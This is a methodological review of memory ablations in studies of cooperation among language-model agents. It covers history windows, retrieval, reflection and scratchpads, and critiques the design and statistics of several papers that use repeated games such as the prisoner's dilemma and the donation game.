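# Memory ablations and reporting standards in studies of cooperation among AI agents

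## The parts of an agent's memory, and what counts as a model's disposition

Researchers study cooperation among AI agents by putting copies of a language model into a repeated game, a simulated community or a market, and watching what they do over many rounds. Before each move, the experimenters' code assembles the text that the model reads, much of which is usually a record of what happened earlier. The code then turns the model's answer into an action. Published results often read like descriptions of character, in which one model forgives, another overfishes the shared lake, and another keeps prices high alongside its competitors. That apparent character can change if the experimenters change the record.

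The backbone model is the language model that produces an agent's decisions. The architecture is everything around it, including memory, that determines what the model reads and how its output becomes an action. An ablation removes or disables one component of the architecture and keeps the rest, to see what that component contributes. A tendency to cooperate, retaliate or exploit counts as a disposition only if it belongs to the backbone model and persists across reasonable architectures. Researchers run memory ablations to find out whether it does.

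### Nothing carries over between calls

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of agent memory, write an agent's action at step $t$ as

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a_t \mid \mathcal{I}, o_t, m_t)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\mathcal{I}$ for a fixed instruction, $o_t$ for what the agent observes now, and $m_t$ for whatever the code has fetched from a memory store $\mathcal{M}$ outside the model. The weights stay frozen throughout, so $m_t$ is all the past the model gets. If an agent still answers a betrayal forty rounds later, the code has put that betrayal, or some text derived from it, back into the prompt.

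The simplest version of $m_t$ is a list of moves. In *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents play four repeated games with a prompt that contains the round number, the rules, a block of past rounds, and a request for brief reasoning followed by a move. Each past round takes one line, which gives the players' moves and the resulting payoff. The prompt does not include the agent's reasoning from earlier rounds. If the block is empty, the agent still sees the round number but cannot tell a partner that has cooperated from one that has defected.

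An agent's memory configuration is the full set of choices about what it stores, retrieves, condenses and sees of its past. These choices include how many past rounds to show, in what format, and whether to include payoffs and past reasoning.

### From the event log to the prompt

Agents in simulated societies need a more complex memory than a list of moves. The standard example is *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023), which placed 25 characters in a small virtual town and ran them on GPT-3.5-turbo. That model is long obsolete, but *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) reports that most retrieval-based memories still use the scoring scheme from *Generative Agents*.

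Data enters through an event log, which Park and colleagues call the memory stream. Each entry holds a sentence describing an event, along with the times the entry was created and last accessed. The log records both the agent's own actions and what it sees others do. To give each character its initial memories, the experimenters wrote a paragraph about the character and split it at the semicolons. Some of these memories are opinions, for instance that a neighbour is a kind man. If the agent then treats the neighbour well, it may be because of the seed text.

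A history window shows the agent the most recent rounds verbatim. Liu and colleagues varied its length from 0 to 80 rounds. The generative agents use verbatim history only in places, such as the dialogue so far when two characters are talking. For most decisions they rely on retrieval, which selects some stored memories by a scoring rule and places them in the prompt:

$$\text{score} = \alpha_{\text{rec}} \cdot \text{recency} + \alpha_{\text{imp}} \cdot \text{importance} + \alpha_{\text{rel}} \cdot \text{relevance}$$

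Recency is $0.995^h$, where $h$ is the number of game hours since the agent last retrieved the memory, so it falls to about 0.89 after a day without retrieval. A memory that is retrieved often keeps a high recency score even if the event is old. Importance is an integer from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns when the entry is created; cleaning a room got a 2 and asking a crush out on a date got an 8. Relevance is the cosine similarity between two embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of the memory and of the current situation. The code rescales each quantity to run from 0 to 1, gives all three a weight of 1, and adds memories to the prompt in ranked order, highest first, until the available space is full.

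In a social dilemma, the weights can change which memories an agent retrieves even when the backbone model stays the same. Suppose an agent holds two equally relevant memories, a two-day-old betrayal with importance 8 and an act of cooperation from this hour with importance 2. After rescaling, the betrayal has recency 0 and importance 1, the cooperative act has the reverse, and they tie under equal weights. *Measure Before You Manage* (2026) adapts the same score to coding agents with weights of 0.5, 3.0 and 2.0 for recency, relevance and importance, which would put the betrayal ahead by 1.5 points. An exercise in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the equal weights but adds a term for emotional charge, multiplied by 1.5 for negative memories, so the betrayal would again score higher if both memories were equally charged.

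The label "generative-agents memory" does not specify a single configuration. Mesa-LLM's *Source code for mesa_llm.memory.episodic_memory*, part of a simulation library, credits the 2023 design but describes its implementation as "not a strict copy of the original code".

Reflection is a separate model call that writes general conclusions from stored events. In the town, it starts when the importance scores of the latest events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times per game day. The code then proceeds as follows:

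1. It gives the model the 100 most recent entries and asks for the 3 most salient high-level questions they can answer.
2. It runs retrieval on each question, which can bring up earlier reflections as well as events.
3. It asks the model for 5 insights, with the numbers of the entries that support each.
4. It stores the insights in the log, where they compete for retrieval like any other entry.

Park and colleagues give the example of Klaus, a student who was asked whom he would like to spend an hour with. With only raw observations to go on, he picked the dorm neighbour he ran into most often, but with reflections he picked Maria, who shares his interest in research. In a repeated game, the same step could turn a few defections into "this partner can't be trusted". Luo and colleagues point out that a stored reflection is an independent entry, detached from the events behind it. A prompt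 can therefore include the conclusion without any of the evidence.

Summarization replaces a stretch of history with a shorter text. Generative agents have a cached self-description, which the code rebuilds at regular intervals by retrieving and condensing entries about the character's core traits, occupation and feelings about recent progress. Many prompts include this description. *The Role of Summarization in Generative Agents* (2023) notes that planning also draws on a summary of whatever the agent is observing. Summaries lose detail. When Park and colleagues condensed everything one character had experienced, her answers became uninformative. In a game, a summary might omit the order of moves, and an agent that reads "my partner mostly cooperated" can't copy its partner's last move.

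A scratchpad is free text that an agent writes for itself and reads back on later turns. In the town, the closest thing to a scratchpad is an agent's plan. The model drafts the agent's day in five to eight chunks and later breaks them into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. The code stores the plan in the log. Without a plan, Klaus ate lunch at 12:00, 12:30 and 1:00.

*From Individual to Society* (2024), a survey of social simulations, divides memory more coarsely, into writing, retrieval and reflection. The finer division is more useful for ablation because an experimenter can switch off each part separately, though never without some effect on the others. For example, turning off reflection also changes which memories are available for retrieval.

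### The games, and how studies score them

Most of the evidence on social dilemmas comes from five games. The payoffs below come from Liu and colleagues, except those for the common-pool resource game, which they did not study.

- In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Mutual cooperation pays 200 points each and mutual defection 100 each. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 300, and the cooperator does worst of all.
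- In the public goods game, players decide whether to contribute to a pool that the experimenter multiplies and divides equally. With three players and a multiplier of 1.5, a contributed point returns half a point to its contributor. Keeping the point always pays better individually, yet everyone ends with 1.5 points if all contribute and 1 if nobody does.
- In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim a number from 2 to 5. Equal claims pay out as stated. Otherwise both receive the lower claim, plus 2 for the player who made it and minus 2 for the other, so each player wants to undercut slightly and the logic runs down to 2.
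- The trust game classically has one player hand over money, which grows, and the other decide how much to return. The version here is simultaneous. Mutual cooperation pays 10 each and mutual defection 4, and one of the two roles can take 20 by betraying a partner who cooperates.
- In a common-pool resource game, several agents harvest from a stock that regrows, such as fish in a lake. Each gains by taking more, and if they take too much together the stock collapses.

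The cooperation rate is the share of decisions in a run that are cooperative, where a run is one complete simulation from one starting seed. Studies should average over runs because the rounds within a run share one history. An early accident can affect every later round, so a game of 500 rounds provides far fewer than 500 independent observations.

The rate also depends on which choice counts as cooperative. In the traveler's dilemma, Liu and colleagues count only a claim of 5 as cooperative. Llama-4-Scout-17B, with a window of one round, had a cooperation rate of 0.4%, but its average payoff was about 4 points a round, compared with 5 for full cooperation. That fits two agents that had settled on claiming 4, which few people would call uncooperative.

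### Why one number has several causes

An observed cooperation rate depends on the backbone model, on the rule that turns the past into prompt text, and on the content of that past. But the model helped to write that content. In the notation above, $a_t$ goes into $\mathcal{M}$ and comes back as part of $m_{t+1}$, $m_{t+2}$ and later memories for as long as the memory rule keeps it visible. Liu and colleagues describe how this could prolong a conflict: a stray defection provokes a retaliation, and with a long window the record of both stays in the prompt for many rounds, making further defection more likely. A two-round window removes that record almost at once. Since all players in a game were copies of the same backbone model, a small difference between two models in early defection rates could grow into a large difference in the content of their later prompts.

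In a generative-agents architecture, the model affects memory at even more points. It rates the importance of events, writes the reflections and summaries, drafts the plans, and in the original implementation also produces the embeddings. A model that rates typical events at 8 for importance triggers reflection after 19 of them, while a model that rates the same events at 2 triggers it after 76. Two studies can therefore run identical code on different models and give them different memories.

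When Park and colleagues tested how believable their agents were with components disabled, they let every version draw on the same two-day past, because separate simulations would have diverged. Researchers can compare models in a similar way by giving each one an identical recorded past.

In *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, a review of language models in social simulation, Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that one can't evaluate the models separately from the mechanisms that turn their outputs into actions and interactions. That seems right for a single simulation, but researchers may be able to separate the contributions of the model and the mechanism if they vary the mechanism across simulations.

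### Three kinds of claim

A sentence like "GPT-OSS-20B is cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma" can have at least three meanings, and the results table in Liu and colleagues shows how much they differ.

A reported cooperation rate can be a claim about one system as built. Agents running on GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time with a memory window of two rounds, and 20.6% of the time with a window of 80 rounds. The first figure is a good finding about the two-round system, and it may be the only one that matters to a company about to deploy exactly that system.

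A claim about a model's disposition can be a claim about its average behavior across memory configurations. Across all nine window lengths, GPT-OSS-20B has an unweighted average cooperation rate of about 48%. This average partly reflects the model, since another model tested in the same nine settings would get its own average. But it also depends heavily on which settings are included. The five windows of up to five rounds average 72%, and the four longer ones average 18%. The average can also be far from the rate in any individual setting. No window with any history in it gave this model a rate between 37% and 84%. A study that reports an average should therefore also report the settings, the weights and the spread.

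A statement about a model's disposition can also be a claim about the model under every reasonable configuration. Most readers will understand a word like "forgiving" this way. This kind of claim is by far the hardest to support, because one counterexample refutes it.

Only the claims about an average and about every reasonable configuration are claims about disposition. Researchers testing those claims hope to find a pattern that changes with the model and persists when the architecture changes. Social simulation normally has a different aim. Taillandier and colleagues require exploratory simulations to give the same qualitative pattern when the experimenter swaps the model.

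"Reasonable" should be defined before the results come in, so that experimenters can't use it to discard inconvenient ones. A workable test is whether a competent experimenter could have chosen the configuration for the same question, and whether it gives the agent the information that the behaviour requires. An agent with no history can't retaliate, so a zero-length window is fair evidence about whether a model cooperates unconditionally, but not about whether it retaliates. Plain errors don't count as reasonable alternatives, although they can affect results as much as any design choice. *ODD+LLM* (Downes, 2026) used a different model to reimplement a published simulation in which agents converge on a shared name. Leaving out one easily overlooked instruction raised the share of runs that settled on the agents' individually favoured name from 0.35 to 1.00.

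Whether a model counts as immune to memory length can depend on whether a length of zero is included. Liu and colleagues classify 10 of their 28 combinations of model and game as immune, meaning at least 95% cooperation at every length. Those lengths can't include zero, because in their table only Llama-3.3-70B in the traveler's dilemma reaches 95% there. That combination stays at or above 95% at all nine lengths, with or without written reasoning. It is about as good a candidate for a disposition as the study contains, though the study did not vary retrieval, reflection or summarization. The disposition seems limited to that game, since in the trust game, with written reasoning, the same model cooperated 100% of the time with one round of history and 6.9% of the time with eighty.

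## Removing memory components one at a time

Memory ablations are difficult mainly because removing one component can also remove other things, and because the remaining components may perform some of the same functions.

### The procedure

1. List every component that can put text about the past into a prompt. Include things that people don't usually file under memory, such as a plan, a cached self-description or a log of other agents' messages.
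2. Run the full agent on a set of seeds.
3. Disable one component and keep the others. Record what "disabled" means in the code, because a component that writes nothing differs from one that still writes text which never reaches the prompt.
4. Rerun on the same seeds.
5. Compute one cooperation rate per run, subtract the ablated run from the full run with the same seed, and average the differences.

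Shared seeds give both versions the same pairings, starting stock and programmed accidents, but the runs soon diverge. Once one agent makes a different move, later prompts differ, and a model behind a commercial interface may give different outputs even for identical prompts. It's therefore worth running the unchanged agent a second time on fresh seeds to measure this variation. If two sets of runs with the same agent differ by 10 points, an 8-point change in cooperation after an ablation is weak evidence of an effect.

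Another simple check is to compare opening moves with and without the component. No agent has stored a reflection or a summary before the first round, so removing either should not change the first move beyond sampling noise. If it does, the removal has altered something besides memory.

### What else disappears with a component

Removing reflection, for example, shortens the prompt, reduces the number of model calls, and may lead the model to write less about the game before it moves. Retrieval may fill the freed space in the prompt with other memories. The ablation also removes the instruction that produced the reflections, which may have asked the model to consider whether its partners are trustworthy. Any of these changes could affect the cooperation rate.

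| Side effect of the removal | Control |
|---|---|
| Shorter prompt | Neutral filler of the same length, in the same place |
| Fewer model calls | A dummy call that reads the same events and returns text without conclusions |
| Less reasoning before the move | The same reasoning setting, and the same request for a short justification, in both versions |
| Loss of an instruction | Keep the instruction in the decision prompt and drop only the stored output |
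| Room for other memories | Log what retrieval selects, and run once with the gap open and once with filler in it |

The filler text should not itself affect cooperation. A paragraph about the layout of the game screen is probably neutral, but one about famous business partnerships is not. Getting the same cooperation rate with two different fillers is better evidence of neutrality than testing only one.

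If the code discards a dummy call's output, the call can equalise cost and running time but can't affect the decision. The output has to enter the prompt to control for the extra processing. It could restate the last three rounds without judging any agent, provided the prompt already shows those rounds. Otherwise the control itself adds memory.

Researchers who remove reflections can let other memories move up into the space or put filler there, depending on the question. Letting other memories move up shows the effect a developer would get by deleting the component. Using filler gives a result closer to what the content of the reflections contributes.

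### Removal during the run, or only afterwards

In the best-known ablation in this field, from the 2023 study of the virtual town, Park and colleagues restricted the agents' memory only after the simulation had run. The agents spent two simulated days with the full architecture, and were then interviewed with different parts of their memory available. One version could use observations, plans and reflections, another observations and plans, and another only observations, while the last had no access to the memory stream. A hundred human evaluators ranked the answers by believability, together with answers that crowdworkers had written in character. The full architecture ranked highest, and each further restriction lowered the ranking. Agents with no memory access ranked roughly level with the crowdworkers.

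The versions were ranked by how believable their interview answers were, so the ranking contains no evidence about cooperation. The agents interviewed without reflections had also spent two days acting with them, and those reflections could still have influenced their stored plans. Park and colleagues expected this to make the differences look smaller than in separate simulations. The removals were also cumulative, and no version lost planning while keeping reflection, so the study doesn't measure what planning adds to an agent that reflects.

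The study did not test whether agents without reflection deteriorate over days of simulated life, so it is a mistake to cite this ablation as showing that they do. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the study more loosely, listing the simulated town among studies of cooperation in settings where agents' interests partly conflict. That may fairly describe some of what the characters did, but the ablation can't support it.

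Both timings are useful if a study reports which one it used. Removing the component at a single decision, with the past held fixed, measures its direct effect on that decision. Removing it throughout a run also measures the later effects, including any retaliation that a few extra defections set off.

### Reflection in the donation game

Zhu and colleagues removed reflection while their agents were playing. In each round of their donation game, one agent can give up 1 point so that another gains 5. The recipient then posts a message about the donor, ranging from praise to harsh criticism, to a log that everyone can read. Nine agents play 36 rounds, one for each possible pair. The recipient therefore never gets a chance to return the help, so the donor has to rely on others reading the log. The rules describe the game as endless, with future points only slightly discounted.

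In the full version, agents review what they know and write reflections on how to improve their own long-term payoff, and the code stores these reflections in memory. In the ablated version, agents act only on the current observation and the message history. Zhu and colleagues tested eight models with five seeds each. They also ran versions without the gossip log and without the full prompt's passage on game theory.

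| Cooperation rate (%) | Full agent | No reflection | No game-theory text | No gossip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 98 | 97 | 100 | 0 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 73 | 0 | 46 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 69 | 0 | 69 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 94 | 99 | 98 | 0 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 99 | 98 | 100 | 36 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 94 | 100 | 58 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60 | 98 | 91 | 8 |

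A researcher who tested only o4-mini would conclude that reflection has no effect on cooperation. One who tested only Kimi-K2-Instruct would conclude that cooperation depends on reflection, and one who tested only Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite would conclude that reflection reduces it. Removing reflection lowers the mean cooperation rate across the eight models from 86% to 74%, but no individual model's change is close to that 12-point drop. The ranking also changes. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is the least cooperative of the eight with reflection, but without it Gemini nearly always cooperates, while Kimi and Qwen never cooperate.

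The evidence is stronger for Kimi's and Qwen's falls than for Gemini's rise. Gemini's 60% has a standard error of 22 points, so its 38-point rise is about 1.7 standard errors. Its rate also rose, to 91%, when the experimenters removed only the game-theory passage. Its low score in the full version may have been due to chance over five runs or a reaction to a long prompt. The falls for Kimi and Qwen are about 4.6 and 2.9 standard errors, and all of their runs without reflection ended with no cooperation. Removing the game-theory passage did not change Qwen's rate, which makes it less likely that removing just any paragraph would have had the same effect. Kimi's rate fell to 46% in the same test, so part of its fall without reflection might come from a general sensitivity to the prompt.

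Zhu and colleagues attribute the pattern to reasoning ability, arguing that strong reasoners can do without reflection while weaker models need it to avoid sliding into defection. This explanation fits awkwardly with their own grouping, which puts Kimi and Qwen among the reasoning models. All four chat models cooperated at least 98% of the time without reflection, and it would be odd if they were the stronger reasoners.

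Another possibility is that Kimi and Qwen lost some reasoning along with their memory. The decision prompt asks for a short justification before the action, and the examples published as "reflections" mostly explain the agent's current move. If switching off the module also removed this text, the ablation changed how the models reason in the current round as well as what they remember from earlier ones. Zhu and colleagues don't say whether it did, and report no control for it. Without reflection, Kimi and Qwen defected even on the first move, before any reflections could have been stored. If their full versions cooperated on that move, stored memory can't explain the difference.

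Zhu and colleagues conclude that gossip, rather than reflection, is the main driver of cooperation, and the last column supports them. But removing gossip both deletes a shared memory and changes what a self-interested agent should do. They prove that without gossip, constant defection is the game's only equilibrium, because no future partner will learn what a donor did. The removal therefore measures the combined effect of a reputation system and the memory that carries it.

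The small role of reflection in six of the eight models may also be specific to this game. An agent has never dealt with its current partner before, and everything it can learn about that partner is already in the log, often with a judgement attached. Agents would have more to reflect on if they played with the same partners repeatedly.

### Scratchpads in a coordination benchmark

The effect of removing a scratchpad also depends on the model. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) puts teams of three agents into a survival game with exploring, crafting, trading and combat. Some tasks require several agents to act in the same step, and others require one agent to start something and another to finish it within a short time. The coordination score is the percentage of the maximum reward earned on these tasks, and the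 base score is the same percentage for everything else. By default, each agent reads its last eight observations and actions, messages from teammates, and its own scratchpad.

On the hardest setting, removing the scratchpad from Gemini 3.1 Pro lowered its coordination score from 17.5 to 13.1, while its base score barely changed, from 13.8 to 13.6. The second model, Gemma-4-31B, went from 8.8 to 8.6 on coordination and from 7.3 to 8.6 on its base score, with overlapping confidence intervals on both. Gemini's drop in coordination is also uncertain, because it rests on ten seeds and the ablated mean is only just outside the full agent's 95% interval of 13.5 to 21.5.

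The contents of the two models' scratchpads may explain the difference. Tessera and colleagues had another model annotate a sample of entries, and found an ordered plan in 68.7% of Gemini's and 32.5% of Gemma's. Gemma mostly wrote a single line of coordinates and status information, much of which the next observation would show anyway, so removing the scratchpad took less information away from Gemma than from Gemini, which often lost a plan. Experimenters should therefore read what a component contains before they remove it, and publish a sample of the contents with the result.

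These scores measure whether a team can carry out a joint plan, not whether an agent is willing to give something up for others. In a social dilemma, removing a scratchpad might lower cooperation because the agents forget an agreement they would otherwise have kept. The cooperation rate alone can't distinguish this memory failure from a change of intention.

The same experiments show why a memory ablation has to hold reasoning constant. Turning Gemini's reasoning down to its lowest setting cut its coordination score to 9.7 and its base score to 10.3, a larger loss than from removing the scratchpad. Only removing messages between teammates lowered coordination more, to 5.3 for Gemini and 3.8 for Gemma. If a memory ablation accidentally reduces reasoning too, the reduced reasoning could account for most of the effect.

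### Components that do each other's work

Gemma wrote longer scratchpad entries when its reasoning was switched off, averaging 228 characters instead of 153. The share of entries containing words about the future, such as "will" or "next", rose from 36.6% to 73.9%. Tessera and colleagues suggest that Gemma may have used the scratchpad to make up for the missing reasoning, although its scores still fell. When one component can make up for the loss of another, removing them one at a time understates what each contributes.

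Suppose two agents agree in round 3 to cooperate for the rest of the game. The agreement can appear in later prompts if retrieval fetches the original exchange or if a reflection such as "we have a deal" mentions it. The code always includes the newest reflection in the prompt, so the agreement can appear there even without retrieval.

| Cooperation rate (invented) | Retrieval on | Retrieval off |
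|---|---|---|
| Reflection on | 80% | 77% |
| Reflection off | 78% | 35% |

Removing reflection alone lowers the score by 2 points and removing retrieval alone lowers it by 3, so a study that removed only one component at a time would suggest that neither matters much. Removing both lowers the score by 45 points. Reflection adds 2 points when retrieval is on and 42 when it is off, so its contribution has no single value.

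Components can also depend on each other. Kimi-K2-Instruct cooperated 73% of the time in the donation game when it had both reflection and gossip, and never when either was missing. Removing each component separately therefore lowers cooperation by 73 percentage points. Adding the two effects gives 146 points, twice the largest drop possible.

Testing every combination of five components takes 32 configurations, while testing the full agent and five single removals takes 6. As a compromise, the experimenter can test 12 configurations by removing each component from the full agent and also adding each one to a bare agent that has none of them. If a component seems to have no effect when removed but helps when added, another component can probably substitute for it. In the invented example, adding reflection to the bare agent raises cooperation from 35% to 77%. If a component has an effect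 when removed but none when added, it probably works only in combination with another component. The experimenter can then test all four combinations only for pairs that seem to interact.

In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, Cross, Haber and Yamins mostly added components rather than removing them. They began with GPT-4o agents that had a summary of observations, an assessment of the situation and a decision step, and added components until the agents reproduced published results from human experiments. In one of these experiments, a bystander watches a player keep all the money and may pay $2 to take $6 from that player. A newcomer then decides how much money to entrust to the bystander. Humans entrust more to bystanders who punished the player.

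The bare agents punished every time, so newcomers had no non-punishers to compare them with. Giving the agents personas produced both punishers and non-punishers, but newcomers treated them alike. Newcomers sent more to punishers than to non-punishers (22% more) only after Cross and colleagues added a theory-of-mind step, a separate prompt about what the partner thinks and intends. The test without that step had a smaller sample (100, compared with 400), but an effect of the same size should still have given a t-statistic of about 3, and the observed value was −0.57.

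The agents always had a summary of past events, but they were not prompted to consider the partner's past behaviour when deciding. An observer who saw only how much money they sent might have concluded that they had forgotten who punished. A researcher can test whether an agent has forgotten by asking it a factual question about its partner's earlier moves, in a separate call that doesn't affect the game. If the agent answers correctly but ignores the fact when it acts, the problem is how it uses its memory.

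Cross and colleagues also simulated a public goods game in which players could gossip about each other and, in one condition, vote to exclude someone for a round. Agents with personas and theory of mind reproduced three of six human patterns. One pattern they missed was the decline in contributions over the rounds of the basic game. Adding a strategy step, which asks the agent to think about maximising its long-term earnings, produced that decline and raised the total to five. Because this step gives the agent a goal, the decline is weak evidence about how GPT-4o behaves when nobody mentions earnings.

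Cross and colleagues also tested a step about emotions, both alone and with the strategy step, which completed a two-by-two design. On its own, the emotion step made contributions higher under gossip alone than under gossip with exclusion, the reverse of the human result. Adding it to the strategy step gave results much like those for strategy alone. Testing the emotion step in only one of these settings would have made it look either harmful or irrelevant. They never removed the observation summary, so they tested what agents do with a record of the past, not whether agents need one.

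Even a full two-by-two test can miss a substitute among the components it does not vary. In *Outwit, Outplay, Out-Generate*, Thudium, Cimini and colleagues had GPT-4 agents play a game modelled on the television show *Survivor*, in which contestants vote each other out. All agents had an event log, retrieval and reflection adapted from the virtual town. The researchers varied which agents also had a goals module, which sets objectives each round and scores progress towards them, and an impressions module, which keeps notes on the other players. Each game had eight players: two with both modules, two with only goals, two with only impressions and two with neither. Over 23 games, the four versions did not differ detectably in how long they survived (p = 0.48).

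One reason could be that every agent was already prompted during reflection to consider its key partnerships and how well its strategy was working, which is close to what the two modules cover. Testing this would require removing reflection as well. The modules did change behaviour. Conversation made up 72.6% of all recorded actions, but agents with both modules talked less than the others and spent more of their turns moving around and handling objects. Cooperation studies that record only the final payoff can miss changes like this, since two versions of an agent can reach the same payoff in different ways.

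Survival in this game is also relative, because when one player lasts longer, another is out sooner. A typical full game costs more than $300, so mixing all four versions in every game saves money, but it can only show whether a module gives an agent an edge over the other players. In studies of cooperation, researchers usually want to know what happens when the whole group has a component or lacks it. For that, they need runs in which every agent loses the component. If they also want to measure its effect on an individual, they need separate runs in which one agent loses it and its partners keep it.

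## Varying how much is remembered and what it says

An ablation tests only two states of a component, but a history window can take many lengths, and lengthening it doesn't always push cooperation in the same direction. Liu and colleagues got these results from copies of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in the prisoner's dilemma:

| Rounds shown | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
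|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation rate (%) | 47.4 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 84.9 | 36.2 | 23.4 | 16.7 | 12.3 | 20.6 |

In the sweep, cooperation peaks with one remembered round, and the largest drop, of 49 points, comes between three and five. A researcher who compared only zero and two rounds would conclude that memory raises cooperation by 45 points, while comparing only zero and 80 would suggest that it lowers cooperation by 27. It therefore makes sense to test short windows closely and space the longer ones out, for example by doubling. The longest useful window depends on the length of the game. Windows of 40 and 80 show the same rounds up to round 41, so they never differ in a 20-round game.

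A length sweep still changes two things at once, because a longer memory window lengthens the prompt and adds older events to it. A model might cooperate less because it handles long prompts badly, or because the added events include defections. An accurate summary should help if length is the problem, because it is short, but it may not help if the defections are the problem, because it still reports them. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter has to vary the length with neutral content and vary the content at a fixed length.

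### The sweep in *The Memory Curse*

Liu and colleagues tested seven open-weight models in four games, with nine memory windows from 0 to 80 rounds and three seeds for each combination. None of the models is among the strongest of 2026, so the exact rates may not carry over to newer ones. In the prompt, the researchers told the agents that there was a 99% chance of another round and asked them to maximise their total long-run payoff. They also stated how many past rounds the agents could see, so changing the window changed that sentence as well as the record.

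The length of the runs is not quite clear. Liu and colleagues describe 500 rounds, but also write that each game continued with probability 0.99 after every round, up to 500. If the code ended games at random, an average run would last about 99 rounds, and more than half of the runs would end before an 80-round window filled. Other passages mention runs of 500 rounds each, so the full length is more likely.

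Liu and colleagues class 10 of the 28 combinations of model and game as immune to longer histories (at least 95% cooperation) and the other 18 as declining. In their results table, however, only nine combinations stay at or above 95% at every window from two rounds upward, and only eight do so from one round upward. The tenth on the published list, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in the trust game, cooperated 98.0% of the time with two rounds, 90.2% with ten, and at least 98% from 20 upward. The dip may be noise, since the standard deviation at ten rounds is 7.6 points, but this combination doesn't meet the stated criterion.

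All 18 combinations have a lower cooperation rate with 80 rounds of history than with two, and the fall is more than 20 points in 15 of them. The general direction is therefore well supported for these models, but the falls vary a lot in size. Mistral-7B has the three smallest. In the trust game its rate went from 37.8% to 34.8%, and it cooperated less with one round of history (21.8%) than with 80. Liu and colleagues call the pattern in the 18 combinations severe and monotonic, which doesn't fit this case or GPT-OSS-120B in the traveler's dilemma, where the rate went from 78.4% at five rounds to 100% at ten and 12.6% at 80.

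Some of the averages are far from the result of any single run. At 40 rounds, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 34.2% cooperation in the traveler's dilemma, with a standard deviation of 46.6 points. With three runs, this is only possible if agents cooperated most of the time in one run and hardly at all in the other two. A longer window may have made cooperation more likely to collapse rather than making agents gradually less cooperative. Plotting the runs separately would show which happened.

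Three seeds were also evidently too few to show how much runs can differ. For GPT-OSS-20B in the public goods game with 80 rounds, the main table gives 5.2% with a standard deviation of 0.4, but a later table gives 21.2% with a standard deviation of 22.3 for what should be the same condition.

### Replacing the record without shortening it

To separate content from length, Liu and colleagues used content substitution in the trust game. The agents always saw 80 rounds, but the code replaced the oldest ones with invented rounds in which both players had cooperated and earned 10 points each. The last column below shows the strongest version, in which only the two most recent rounds were real and the other 78 were invented.

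| Cooperation rate (%) | 2 real rounds | 80 real rounds | 2 real + 78 invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 51.2 | 9.5 | 84.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7 | 3.4 | 36.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.8 | 6.9 | 97.4 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 45.0 | 2.2 | 87.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8 | 34.8 | 45.4 |

The histories in the last two columns have the same length, so the difference between the columns comes from the content. A long history is not enough to make these models defect. Liu and colleagues also conclude that content, rather than length, drives the decline in cooperation, but the experiment doesn't fully support that. All five models cooperated more with the invented record than with a plain two-round window, so the 78 invented rounds gave the agents a reason to trust each other as well as cancelling out a bad history. That added trust could hide a harmful effect of length.

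Mistral-7B may show such an effect. It cooperated 38.3% of the time when it saw only 40 real rounds. Adding 40 invented cooperative rounds before them lowered the rate to 28.5%, and the rate fell similarly with 10 and 20 real rounds. Either the longer prompt reduced cooperation, or a partner that had always cooperated in the early rounds looked easy to exploit. The other four models mostly cooperated more when invented rounds were added. With 20 real rounds, for example, Llama-4-Scout-17B's rate rose from 10.2% to 45.6%.

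A few more conditions would settle most of this:

| Visible history | Compared with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2 real rounds + 78 lines of neutral text | 2 real rounds | Length |
| 2 real rounds + 78 invented cooperative rounds | 2 real rounds + 78 neutral lines | A good record |
| 2 real rounds + 78 invented defections | 2 real rounds + 78 neutral lines | A bad record |
| 80 real rounds in random order | 80 real rounds in the true order | The order of events |

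The invented rounds should also be believable. A history of 80 rounds contradicts a prompt that announces round 3, so the experimenter should either start substituting at round 81 or change the round number to match.

A second experiment comes closer to an ideal test because it compares two invented histories of equal length. In the traveler's dilemma, one history showed both players always claiming 5, and the other mixed such rounds with rounds in which both claimed 2. When the histories ended with two real rounds, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 41.8% of the time after the purely cooperative history and 3.1% after the mixed one. For Mistral-7B, the rates were 52.4% and 28.8%. This is good evidence that the content of the history matters for these two models.

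The two Llama models almost always cooperated in both versions, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign of immunity. However, the mixed history copied the original proportions of high and low claims. If those proportions came from each model's own games, the Llama models would have seen hardly any low claims, because they almost never made any.

### Editing the memory partway through a game

In *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues changed the history in the middle of a game. Four commercial models played 20 rounds against a scripted opponent that always defected. At round 14, the code either left the history alone, deleted the opponent's defections, or cut the history to the last three or seven rounds. Cooperation then fell by 5.1 points with the defections deleted, by 4.4 with the history cut to three rounds, and by 7.0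 with it cut to seven.

Monoli and colleagues conclude that the agents had settled into retaliation that continued after the evidence for it was gone. But cooperation also fell by 5.4 points in the control condition, where nobody edited the history. The largest difference from the control was 1.7 points, or about five of the 288 decisions made after the change in each condition. The averages also combine runs with memory on and runs with memory off, and the runs with memory off had little or no history to edit.

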